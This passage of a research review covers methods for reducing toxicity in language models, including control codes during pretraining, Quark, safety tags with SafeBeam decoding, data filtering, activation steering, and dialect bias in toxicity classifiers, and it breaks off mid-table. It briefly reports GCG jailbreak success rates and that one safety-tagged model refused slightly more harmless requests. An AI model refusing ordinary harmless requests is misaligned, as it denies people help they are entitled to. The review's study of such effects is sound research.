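Unlikelihood training did much better, with an average of 0.008 for its worst prompt. It also did unusually well on a fixed set of difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. This is likely because it directly lowers the probability of abusive words, including after other abusive words. Conditional training keeps those words available under the "bad" code, and its training data contains no examples of a "good" token followed by abusive text, as happens when the prompt is abusive. But unlikelihood training's low accuracy on LAMBADA suggests that it got this protection partly by damaging the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

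### Adding the codes halfway, or near the end

To test whether the codes had to be present from the start of pretraining, Korbak and colleagues took copies of the standard model saved after 50% and 90% of its training. They trained these copies on the remaining 1.66 billion and roughly 300 million tokens, respectively, using the toxicity feedback with each of the five objectives. The documents and their order were the same as in the original runs.

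Adding codes late in training reduced toxicity, but neither model that got them late matched the toxicity score of 0.0011 reached by the model that had codes throughout. The model with codes for only the last tenth of training did worse than the one with codes for the last half. The paper shows the toxicity results for these two models only as curves. It gives exact numbers for late codes only in the experiment on personal information, where the score measures how often such information appears. In that experiment, the model with codes throughout scored 0.0013, the one with codes for the last half scored 0.0018, and the one with codes for the last tenth scored 0.0023.

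Adding codes late also gave less protection against provocative prompts. For toxicity, using codes throughout training always protected better than using them only for the last tenth, and usually better than using them only for the last half. Even a tenth was a large share by the standards of the time. Two 2022 projects that Korbak and colleagues cite used between 0.1% and 1.6% of their training budget for finetuning.

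Part of the disadvantage comes from having to add "good" and "bad" tokens to a finished model's vocabulary. The researchers initialised each new token's embedding to the average of the existing ones plus a little noise, but toxicity and general ability were still noticeably worse for about the first 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run.

The late models also had fewer labelled examples. If 5% of the text was "good", the model with codes for the last tenth of training was trained on about 15 million tokens under that code, compared with about 166 million for the model with codes throughout. Toxicity was still falling when the full run ended, so some of the gap may be due to the amount of labelled text rather than its timing.

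Korbak and colleagues suspect that timing itself matters, because learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. They call this the "Fresh Start Hypothesis" and concede that they don't have strong evidence for it. Earlier research found that language models retain much of their training data while learning new tasks, and that larger models retain more, but nothing in those models' training rewarded forgetting.

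The successful model learned plenty of abusive text under the "bad" code. If the hypothesis is right, its advantage would have to be that it learned from the beginning to keep this text separate from other text, while the standard model first learned to mix the two and then had to separate them.

Korbak and colleagues also left out their attempts to correct the finished model with reinforcement learning, which did worse than ordinary finetuning. Their results are therefore weak evidence against well-tuned reinforcement learning.

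### Late codes that work

An experiment from the previous year shows that codes can be very effective in a finished model. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, taught GPT-2 Large a set of codes using text that the model had written itself. The method repeats a cycle:

1. The model continues about 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scores the continuations.
2. The program adds them to a pool, sorts the pool from most to least toxic, and divides it into five groups of equal size. Each group has its own code.
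3. The model trains on continuations from all five groups, with the right code in front of each prompt. A KL penalty keeps its predictions close to those of the original GPT-2.
4. The model writes new continuations under the code for the cleanest group, and the cycle starts again.

The cleanest group gets cleaner with each cycle because the new samples improve the pool, so its code comes to stand for text that the original model rarely wrote. The user supplies this code when generating text.

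Lu and colleagues tested Quark on the same 10,000 nontoxic prompts that Liu and colleagues had used for DExperts. This makes it one of the few experiments to compare control codes and decoding-time methods for toxicity on the same model. They also trained a version of GPT-2 with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The perplexity in the table comes from a larger model, GPT-2 XL, reading the output:

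| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 0.520 | 11.3 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.4 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 12.5 |

Quark had advantages in this comparison because it trained on scores from Perspective, which also scored the test outputs, and on prompts from the same collection as the test prompts. Perspective may also have changed between measurements, since the figures for GeDi and DExperts came from Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper, while Lu and colleagues queried Perspective in the first half of 2022.

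Quark's advantage also held on prompts it had not trained on, taken from a creative writing collection. There it reduced the toxicity probability from 0.610 to 0.018, compared with 0.050 for GeDi and 0.156 for DExperts. Human raters saw smaller differences on the original prompts. They judged Quark's text less toxic than DExperts' in 14% of pairs and more toxic in 10%. When they compared Quark with PPO, they judged each less toxic in 12% of pairs.

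Lu and colleagues also tested how much the codes and the repeated sampling each contributed. On a validation set, the full method had a toxicity probability of 0.035. This rose to 0.146 when they removed the codes and trained only on the cleanest group, and to 0.183 when they kept the codes but always drew new samples from the original GPT-2.

A version that sampled under the best code and then trained only on the cleanest group was even less toxic, at 0.014, but its perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and its share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Training on the more toxic groups as well seems to have kept the model's language varied, much as the "bad" sentences probably preserved general ability in Korbak and colleagues' model.

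Quark uses codes, but it is a post-hoc intervention under the definition used here. In the timing experiment, codes that a finished model learned from a fixed corpus did worse than codes learned throughout pretraining. Quark's success limits how far that result applies, because it shows that a finished model can learn strong codes from its own scored output. Quark's labels were also far more informative than ATCON's. Its five equal groups allow up to 2.3 bits per label, and each label described only the continuation that the model had to write.

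### Labels in larger models

Google used Perspective to identify toxic text for PaLM 2's control tokens in 2023. But *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training corpus and reviews how companies prepared theirs, found that Google gave too little detail to reproduce the method. Google did not say whether it labelled sentences or longer passages, what score counted as toxic, or whether it also removed toxic text. Outside researchers therefore can't tell how much PaLM 2's good results on toxicity depended on those choices, or separate the effect of the codes from that of any filtering.

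Two years later, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) documented their attempt more fully in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times the size of Korbak and colleagues' models, and targeted a broader range of harm than toxic language. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out, including requests for help with fraud or hacking. A politely worded guide to stealing passwords counts as a failure on this measure but would get a low toxicity score.

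Maini and colleagues scored web text for safety from 0 (safe) to 5. They had a language model rewrite text scored 1 to 3 so that it explained the risks, and turn text scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They then converted such dialogues into essays on why the request was wrong.

They also inserted a special token, the harmfulness tag, at random in about 5% of positions in unsafe passages, and never in safe text.

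This tag works differently from the codes described so far, because the user never supplies it. The model learns to predict it, and since it appears in about one position in twenty of unsafe text and nowhere else, its probability works as a built-in classifier:

p(tag next | text) ≈ 0.05 · p(unsafe | text)

A decoding method called SafeBeam uses this probability. It keeps several candidate texts, extends each by one token, and checks how likely the tag is to come next. It discards the half of the extended candidates with the highest tag probabilities and keeps the most fluent of the rest. Safety Pretraining thus combines labels from the start of pretraining with guided decoding after training.

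SafeBeam compares candidates with each other, so it discards half of them after a harmless prompt even if all are safe, and it may have only unsafe ones to choose from after a hostile prompt.

The researchers added these measures one at a time. Before each test, they gave the model the usual instruction and safety training and then finetuned it on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to undo safety training.

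| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral essays | 20.0% |
| All of these with harmfulness tags, using SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Rewriting, refusals and essays account for 18.8 points of the 30.4-point reduction in attack success rate, and tags with SafeBeam account for the other 11.6. Those 11.6 points can't be attributed to the tags alone, because the decoding method changed at the same time. An ordinary beam search, which keeps several candidates but ignores the tag, might also have changed the attack success rate, but Maini and colleagues report no such test. They also didn't pretrain a model on tagged but otherwise unmodified web text, which would have shown the effect of the tags without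 the rewriting.

Maini and colleagues also compared tags in pretraining with tags added only in finetuning. The attack success rate was about 8% with early tags and about 30% with late ones. They conclude that labels have to be present from the start, but the two models seem to have differed in more than timing. The model with late tags had standard pretraining, while the 8% figure matches the model that also had the rewritten text, refusals and essays. Those additions alone brought the rate down to 20.0%. A model with those additions and late tags would have given a cleaner comparison, and it might well have scored below 20%.

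Late tags also reduced the rate, from 38.8% to about 30%. The early tags needed reinforcement during instruction tuning, so Maini and colleagues included a small share of tagged examples to make sure the model kept interpreting the tag correctly.

### The best starting point depends on the decoding method

Several of the same researchers then studied timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They again trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Before that point, the models were trained only on safe text. The researchers also trained models on the rewritten text and refusals without tags.

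The table gives the starting point that led to the lowest attack success rate. In ordinary sampling, the model chose each token from its ten most likely candidates. The last row refers to GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a request so that the model complies.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | Start |
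| After safety training | 20% or 60% | Start |
| After further training on mathematics | 20% | Start |
| GCG attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Apart from the GCG attack, the pattern is fairly clear. Introducing the label early works best when the decoding method uses it. This fits Korbak and colleagues' experiment, where the model always generated text under the "good" code and did best when it had seen the codes throughout training. When decoding doesn't use the label, starting with a period of ordinary safe text seems to help.

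Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may need to learn language and general knowledge before it can absorb safety lessons properly, but their experiments don't test this. Their explanation for SafeBeam is simpler. The method depends on an accurate tag probability, and a model that sees tags throughout training has more opportunity to learn one.

That explanation concerns the amount of modified text as much as the timing. A model that starts at 0% sees all 600 billion tokens from the modified mixture, compared with 480 billion at 20% and 240 billion at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that more modified text did not consistently make the models safer. This is a good reply for ordinary sampling, where the middle starting points did best. It is less convincing for SafeBeam, where the earliest start usually did best and also supplied the most tagged text.

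The study doesn't test the Fresh Start Hypothesis either. Korbak and colleagues' late models were trained on unfiltered text before they received any codes, so they had abusive patterns to unlearn, whereas Sam and colleagues' late models had been trained only on safe text and had much less to unlearn. A developer adding labels to an existing base model faces the same problem as Korbak and colleagues, so the favourable results for a start at 20% or 60% may not apply.

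With SafeBeam, an early start also led the model to refuse slightly more harmless requests, although the answers it did give were more often helpful.

The models without tags were trained on the same kinds of rewritten text and refusals, so comparing them with the tagged models helps isolate the effect of the tags. Sam and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's hidden states to distinguish safe from harmful text. Starting early made safe and harmful text easier to separate, slightly without tags and more clearly with them. The tags therefore seem to affect the model's internal representations beyond the effect of rewriting.

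The same comparison isn't possible for SafeBeam, which can't run on a model that has never seen the tag. A separate classifier could take the tag's place and discard the riskiest candidates from an untagged model. Sam and colleagues did not try this, although it would have directly compared a label learned in pretraining with a post-hoc classifier.

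## Effects on fluency, knowledge and the recognition of toxicity

At a steering strength of zero, a decoding-time method leaves the base model's fluency, knowledge and toxicity unchanged. Damage to fluency and knowledge appears only as the developer raises the strength, and lowering it reverses the damage. A model trained with control codes has no such setting, because the codes shaped its weights and leaving them out doesn't recover the model that ordinary training would have produced. But a coded model still learns from the toxic text. Korbak and colleagues trained theirs on the same documents as their standard model, and it scored about as well on LAMBADA and GLUE, though its samples were less varied.

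Control codes and post-hoc interventions can both leave toxic text in the training corpus. Filtering removes it, so experiments with filters measure what a model loses without that text.

### What filtering costs

Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 at three thresholds on Perspective's scale. Removing every document that scored above 0.2 kept 85% of the corpus, a threshold of 0.1 kept 57%, and a threshold of 0.05 kept 22%. Under the strictest filter, the model's accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The table gives the loss on two kinds of held-out web text and includes a smaller unfiltered model for comparison:

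| Model | Text scoring below 0.1 | Text scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, unfiltered | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 |
| 417 million parameters, unfiltered | 2.55 | 2.91 |

The strictest filter raised the loss by 7% on the least toxic text (perplexity rose from about 10 to 12) and by 34% on the most toxic (from about 14 to 34).

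Filtering probably has two separate effects, one on the prediction of toxic text and one on general ability. The mildest filter hardly changed the loss on clean text, but it caused more than half of the total increase in loss on toxic text. A model trained on little abuse predicts abuse badly, which is partly the aim of filtering. General ability fell substantially only when the filter discarded most of the corpus, and most of the discarded text was harmless, since only 0.6% of C4's documents have a toxicity score of 0.5 or more.

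*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) supports this reading with a small training corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences slightly harmed the model's performance, but removing an equal number of harmless sentences harmed it just as much, so the decline came from having less text. Rewriting the toxic sentences with a language model, instead of removing them, slightly improved performance.

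*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) rewrote 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan, on the grounds that abusive posts also contain useful facts about the world. But *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which describes another rewriting method, warns that strong detoxification can make text more uniform and weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity. A model trained on such text would have fewer examples of how people express anger without abuse.

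Filtering also made toxicity harder to detect from the model's hidden states. PPLM's classifier uses those states, and its F1 score, which penalises both missed toxicity and false alarms, fell from 0.78 on the unfiltered model to 0.73 under the strictest filter. The drop is modest, but it affects the signal that PPLM and similar methods use for steering.

Human raters barely noticed these losses. None of the interventions that Welbl and colleagues tested changed the share of continuations rated comprehensible or consistent with the prompt by more than 1 percentage point, or the share rated grammatical by more than 4. A short continuation can read well even if the model that wrote it has lost a lot of knowledge.

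Loss can also miss large changes. Suppose a program generates texts and rejects some of them, but accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε. Each text then keeps at least a share ε of its original probability, so the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most

−(ln ε) / n

If the program accepted only one in a hundred texts about sexual health, the loss on a 100-token text about that subject would rise by at most 0.046, or about 2% of the unfiltered model's average loss. Perplexity would hardly change, even though users would almost never see the subject mentioned.

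### Why strong steering damages text

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out how a steering vector affects a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. Their assumptions imply that steering with strength α changes the probability of each next token w to

p_α(w) ∝ p(w) · e^(α · M(w))

Here M(w) is the token's average log-probability in contexts that have the desired property, minus its average in the contrasting contexts. The formula has the same form as the one for DExperts. Suppose a sentence begins "The waiter was" and the vector steers towards friendly text, with M at 2 for "charming", 1 for "polite" and 0 for "busy":

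| Strength | "charming" | "polite" | "busy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

A moderate strength makes both friendly words, "polite" and "charming", more likely. At higher strengths, "polite" becomes less likely again because "charming" has nearly all the probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probabilities of most tokens in their simplified model rise and then fall as strength increases. They observed the same pattern in real models, with a few tokens dominating at high strength.

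In a real transformer, strong steering also leaves the prompt with almost no effect on the output. Before the model computes its logits, it rescales the hidden state to a standard size. If the added vector is much larger than the original state, the rescaled state points almost entirely in the vector's direction, whatever the prompt was. The same few tokens then get the highest logits at every step, so the text repeats itself and drifts away from the subject. At a strength of 200, a vector for joy favored words such as "happiness" and "laughter", and in some cases a steered model produced mostly punctuation.

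Weak steering raises the loss much less than strong steering. Near zero, the loss grows with the square of the strength, because the unsteered model already has the lowest loss it can reach. In the waiter example, the loss rises by about 0.002 at a strength of 0.1 and about 0.009 at 0.2. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this U-shape in all eleven language models they tested, using a million tokens of web text, and concluded that steering always harms overall performance. That conclusion is slightly too strong for detoxification, because web text contains some abuse, which a successfully steered model should predict less well.

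Steering can also interfere with reasoning by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied vectors added to the queries that a transformer compares with its stored keys. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80% of the attention. Steering moved attention from these tokens to less informative ones, more often at higher strengths. When the researchers prevented nearly all shifts in attention, steering stopped working. Blocking only the shifts from important to unimportant tokens kept over 95% of the steering effect and cut the damage to other tasks by a factor of five to seven.

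Guided decoding has a similar problem, because it pushes every token towards the attribute even where the attribute doesn't fit. *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) found that fluency dropped quickly as control strength increased for PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts. When PPLM steered a text about potatoes towards military topics, the output described the potato as one of the world's first war weapons and soon included "it was war war for war". Without steering, GPT-2's likely next words at that point included "vegetables" and "crops", and none of its top candidates was related to the military.

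A control code at its ordinary strength avoids this mismatch because the code was present throughout training, and the model learned to continue from the hidden states the code produces. Amplifying the code brings the mismatch back, as in the earlier example of Julius Caesar and the fashion blogs.

### Invented facts in summaries

In free-form text, factual errors can appear before the language breaks down. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) had 13 models summarise chat dialogues, news articles and scientific papers. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. For each property they wanted to control, such as sentiment, readability or toxicity, the researchers added a fixed vector at strengths from −5 to 5.

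As the strength increased, quality declined in two stages. The models first invented facts that suited the requested tone, such as good news that the article didn't contain. At higher strengths they repeated words associated with the vector. In one check, a language model rated 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1. The vector in this check controlled how simple the language was:

| Steering strength | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
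|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Steering did little damage at strengths up to 1, but doubling the strength to 2 halved fluency and reduced faithfulness by a quarter. Strong steering degraded larger models less.

Toxicity vectors caused the steepest decline, but this result doesn't carry over directly to detoxification. The unsteered summaries contained almost no toxic text, so Braun and colleagues could not measure how well steering removes it. They could only steer towards toxicity, against the models' safety training. This usually worked only at strengths above 2, where the output often became loops of abusive words. Steering away from a trait probably damages coherence less. *Steering at the Source* (2026) tested both directions on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters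 and found that amplifying a trait reduced coherence earlier and more sharply than suppressing it. Standard tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict the loss of coherence in either direction, so a good score on them is weak evidence that steered text still makes sense.

Braun and colleagues also compared steering with asking for the property in the prompt. Prompting hardly affected quality, but it gave weaker control than steering in small models and about equal control in large ones. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Llama averaged −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.27 with a prompt asking for optimism, and 0.79 with a steering strength of 2. Combining the two methods worked best at moderate steering strengths. With a suitable prompt, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model reached a sentiment of about ±0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, whereas steering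 alone needed about 1.5.

Prompting had a clearer advantage in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), where coherence averaged about 88 under prompting and 49.3 under steering. Steered models often abandoned the user's request and displayed the steered behavior instead. Written instructions and control codes both reach the model as ordinary input, which may be why neither harms the text much. But written instructions rely on the model having learned to follow them, which base models do poorly.

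### Steering only where it is needed

Most of what a model writes needs no detoxification, so a method that intervenes everywhere does much of its damage without reducing toxicity. Gu and colleagues addressed this with a regulator that adjusts the steering strength at every token. In its simplest form, the regulator adds up the probabilities that the base model gives to a list of words related to the attribute being controlled. It strengthens the steering when the total is high and leaves the base model's probabilities mostly unchanged when the total is low.

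The researchers tested the regulator by asking for positive continuations of "My dog died" and "The food is awful". Raising the probability of positive text by 10 percentage points increased PPLM's perplexity by about 14 points without the regulator and about 6 with it. For DExperts, the regulator reduced the increase from about 6 points to 3.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, applied the same idea to hidden states. At each layer, a small classifier estimates the probability h that the current token's state t belongs to toxic text. The program then mixes the original state with the steered one, T(t):

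new state = (1 − h) · t + h · T(t)

A harmless token has an h near 0 and passes through almost unchanged. The researchers trained the classifiers on only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. The gate works with different steering methods, including the fixed vector described earlier and LinEAS, which learns a separate adjustment for each layer.

For a fair comparison, each method was set to the strength that removed the most toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering accuracy by more than 3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. CAST, an earlier method, switches steering fully on or off depending on the input.

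| Method | Gemma 2 (2B): toxicity | Gemma 2 (2B): MMLU | Qwen 2.5 (7B): toxicity | Qwen 2.5 (7B): MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18.5% | 53.1% | 29.4% | 74.2% |
| Fixed vector | 4.5% | 51.8% | 14.2% | 73.1% |
| Fixed vector with gate | 3.5% | 51.8% | 9.8% | 73.0% |
| LinEAS | 6.5% | 52.0% | 15.6% | 73.6% |
| LinEAS with gate | 2.3% | 51.6% | 12.8% | 73.8% |
| CAST | 14.1% | 53.1% | 11.1% | 74.3% |

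The gate reduced toxicity in every pairing and left MMLU scores about the same. Its advantage over other selective methods is less consistent. On the Qwen model, CAST removed more toxicity than LinEAS with the gate and lost no accuracy on MMLU, but on Gemma it removed much less than any of the other methods.

The researchers also steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless stand-in for toxicity, and gave it the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. The story had nothing to do with bananas, but with the fixed vector, the model continued it with a discussion of computer code. With the gate, the model continued the story, even at twice the steering strength.

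Selective steering has trade-offs. Braun and colleagues tried skipping tokens whose hidden states already had the desired property, which reduced the damage but weakened control. Other methods correct the hidden states after steering them. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which steers only some tokens, restores each steered state to its original length, and *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a second model to move steered states back into the range that occurs in normal use. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (November 2026) still found that fluency fell at high steering strengths.

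### Toxic training data can make steering easier

A gate or a steering vector works only if toxicity has a recognisable form in the model's hidden states. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, proposed that a model must be trained on plenty of toxic text to develop such a form. Adding toxic text to the training corpus might therefore make the steered model less toxic.

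A model represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. Li and colleagues define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature, measured by the absolute cosine similarity of their directions. If toxicity and medical vocabulary had a similarity of 0.8, moving a hidden state one unit away from toxicity would also move it 0.8 units away from medical vocabulary. In a tiny transformer with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement decreased as the researchers added examples of it.

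Researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus enough 4chan text to make up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then used probes, simple classifiers that read the output of individual attention heads, to recognise toxic statements. The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none. More heads also reached high accuracy, which matters because their steering method acts only on the 30 most accurate heads.

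Without steering, the output generally became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose. With steering, toxicity fell until that share reached 10%, then rose again, but stayed below that of the steered model trained on C4 alone. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic data, using Perspective scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts and the loss on ordinary web text. DPO finetunes a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

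| Training data and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no treatment | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic, no treatment | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
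| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 10% toxic, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

At each steering strength, the model trained on toxic data was less toxic than the clean model. It also lost more fluency, and strong steering raised its perplexity from about 14 to 25. Comparing the models at similar loss is fairer. At a loss of about 2.85, the toxic-data model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). At lower strengths it had a small advantage on RealToxicityPrompts too, since weak steering reduced its toxicity to the level the clean model reached only with medium steering. The benefit of training on toxic data is therefore clear for ToxiGen's prompts about minority groups but modest for general web prompts.

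DPO also benefited from the toxic data, and it did better than medium steering on RealToxicityPrompts, with a lower loss. Ordinary supervised finetuning benefited much less; its ToxiGen score fell only from 39.3 to 37.6.

The toxic data did not visibly harm general knowledge. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2% without 4chan text to 32.8% when it made up 20% of the training data. Random guessing would score 25%, however, so the test is a weak measure of knowledge in models this small. Li and colleagues also ran GCG, the automated attack described earlier, on 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the toxic-data model, a difference of 15 requests.

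Other explanations are possible because the models with 4chan text saw more text in total in the main comparison, and 4chan differs from C4 in style as well as in toxicity. Adding the same amount of civil forum discussion instead would have shown whether the abuse itself was responsible.

The filtering experiments only partly support this account. Welbl and colleagues' classifier got worse when they removed toxic text, as Li and colleagues would expect. But combining a strict filter with PPLM gave less toxic output than PPLM alone. On toxic prompts, PPLM lowered the toxicity probability from 0.87 to 0.76 on the unfiltered model and from 0.41 to 0.37 on the filtered one, a similar proportion. PPLM had only a weak effect on these models, and even unfiltered C4 contains little toxic text, so the experiment may not have reached the range where extra toxic data helps.

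These results are a reason not to filter training data harshly if the developer can be sure that post-hoc steering will always be on. Without steering, the model trained on toxic data is more toxic, scoring 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts against 31.2 for the model trained on clean data.

Conditional training should also benefit from toxic text, because a code can only separate two kinds of text if the corpus contains enough of both. Li and colleagues included two such methods from 2023, both by Prabhumoye and colleagues. MEDA adds a toxicity score to the start of a text, and INST adds a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post". Compared with the untreated clean model, they roughly halved toxicity on ToxiGen, to 22.0 and 19.0, but barely reduced it on RealToxicityPrompts, to 28.3 and 30.1. Their losses were 2.71 and 2.73, higher than with weak steering.

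This comparison probably understates what codes can do. Li and colleagues seem to have trained both versions on the clean corpus, in which toxic labels would have been rare. They were also rare in ATCON's training data, but not in the data for Korbak and colleagues' model. Training MEDA and INST on the mixture with 10% toxic text would show whether it improves codes as much as it improved steering.

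## Label errors and the language of minorities

Control codes, classifiers and steering vectors are all learned from labelled text, including its errors, which affect some groups more than others. Toxicity classifiers tend to give high scores to harmless text that mentions minorities or is written in African-American English (AAE), a variety with its own consistent grammar.

### How a harmless sentence gets a toxic label

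Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, name two causes, one of which is that the people who label training data often don't know African American English (AAE) and mistake it for abuse. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) review the evidence for this in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. In a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE. When the researchers told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators labelled fewer AAE tweets offensive, so some of the error came from the annotators.

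The other cause is that many insults target minorities, so words for these groups are more common in toxic text. Suppose one comment in ten is toxic, and the word "Muslim" appears in 10% of toxic comments and 1% of the rest. Among 1,000 comments, 10 toxic and 9 harmless ones contain the word. Even if every label were correct, a classifier that relied on the word alone would give comments containing it a toxicity score of 0.53, just above the usual cutoff.

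Welbl and colleagues ran Perspective on 10,000 tweets from each of two dialect groups. It gave 27.9% of the tweets in African American English (AAE) a toxicity score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of those in White-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. The two sets weren't matched for content, so part of this gap may reflect what the tweets were about.

### Four post-hoc methods on one model

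Xu and colleagues tested whether detoxification passes these errors on to a language model. They applied four methods to GPT-2 medium: further training on nontoxic comments, PPLM, GeDi, and choosing the least toxic of ten samples. All four used training data from the same labelled collection of online comments.

The researchers then measured perplexity on tweets that Perspective had scored as nontoxic. Crowdworkers had rewritten the AAE tweets in White-aligned English, so the two sets differed in dialect but not in meaning. Another 1,000 tweets contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Selecting the tweets with Perspective probably made the test lenient, because it excluded the harmless tweets that Perspective misjudges most.

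Perplexity still rose much more on the language of minorities. PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 on White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Loss per token rose by about 0.7 and 1.5, respectively. The classifier was trained on comments and the test used tweets, which explains part of the rise.

Without GeDi, the model's perplexity on AAE was about three times its perplexity on White-aligned English. The ratio grew to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength. Perplexity rises steeply when a method makes ordinary words nearly impossible, so this ratio doesn't mean that the model became 400 times worse at writing AAE. The difference in loss per token between the two dialects grew from about 1.1 to 6. For their main comparison, the researchers had to set GeDi's strength to 0.3 because the default of 30 made perplexity almost infinite.

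Crowdworkers also compared the methods' output with plain GPT-2's. The models continued the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and three workers judged each pair of continuations. All four methods made the text less toxic but usually lowered its quality. More than 80% of the workers found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's, and every method except further training made the text less fluent.

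Quality was even lower on every measure after AAE prompts. The largest drop was in relevance, where workers preferred GeDi's text to GPT-2's only half as often after AAE prompts as after White-aligned ones. After one AAE prompt about confronting a man, GeDi continued with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". Xu and colleagues blame the bad labels on crowdworkers' unfamiliarity with AAE, so the workers who rated these texts may also have been poor judges of the dialect. But readers can notice a change of subject without knowing the dialect well.

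### False alarms after detoxification

The same classifier errors distort measurements of how well detoxification works. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per method, including extra samples with high Perspective scores. On average, the human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after strong detoxification, the raters found most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 harmless. One of these, an advertisement for lessons on the "double bass and a bassoon", scored 0.95.

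Even if a classifier's error rates stay the same, the share of its flags that are false alarms should rise as a model's output becomes less toxic. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of the model's output is toxic, about 83% of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification lowers the toxic share of the output to 0.2%, only about 15% of the flagged texts are toxic. Any further fall in the toxicity score would then come mostly from removing harmless text.

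Much of that harmless text is about minorities. Among continuations that scored above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% for the unfiltered model to 30.2% after the strictest filtering of the training data. The share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

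The gap between dialects also depends on who does the scoring. Welbl and colleagues gave tweets in each dialect to the models as prompts. They scored the continuations with Perspective and had people rate 100 continuations for each model and dialect:

| Measure and model | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|
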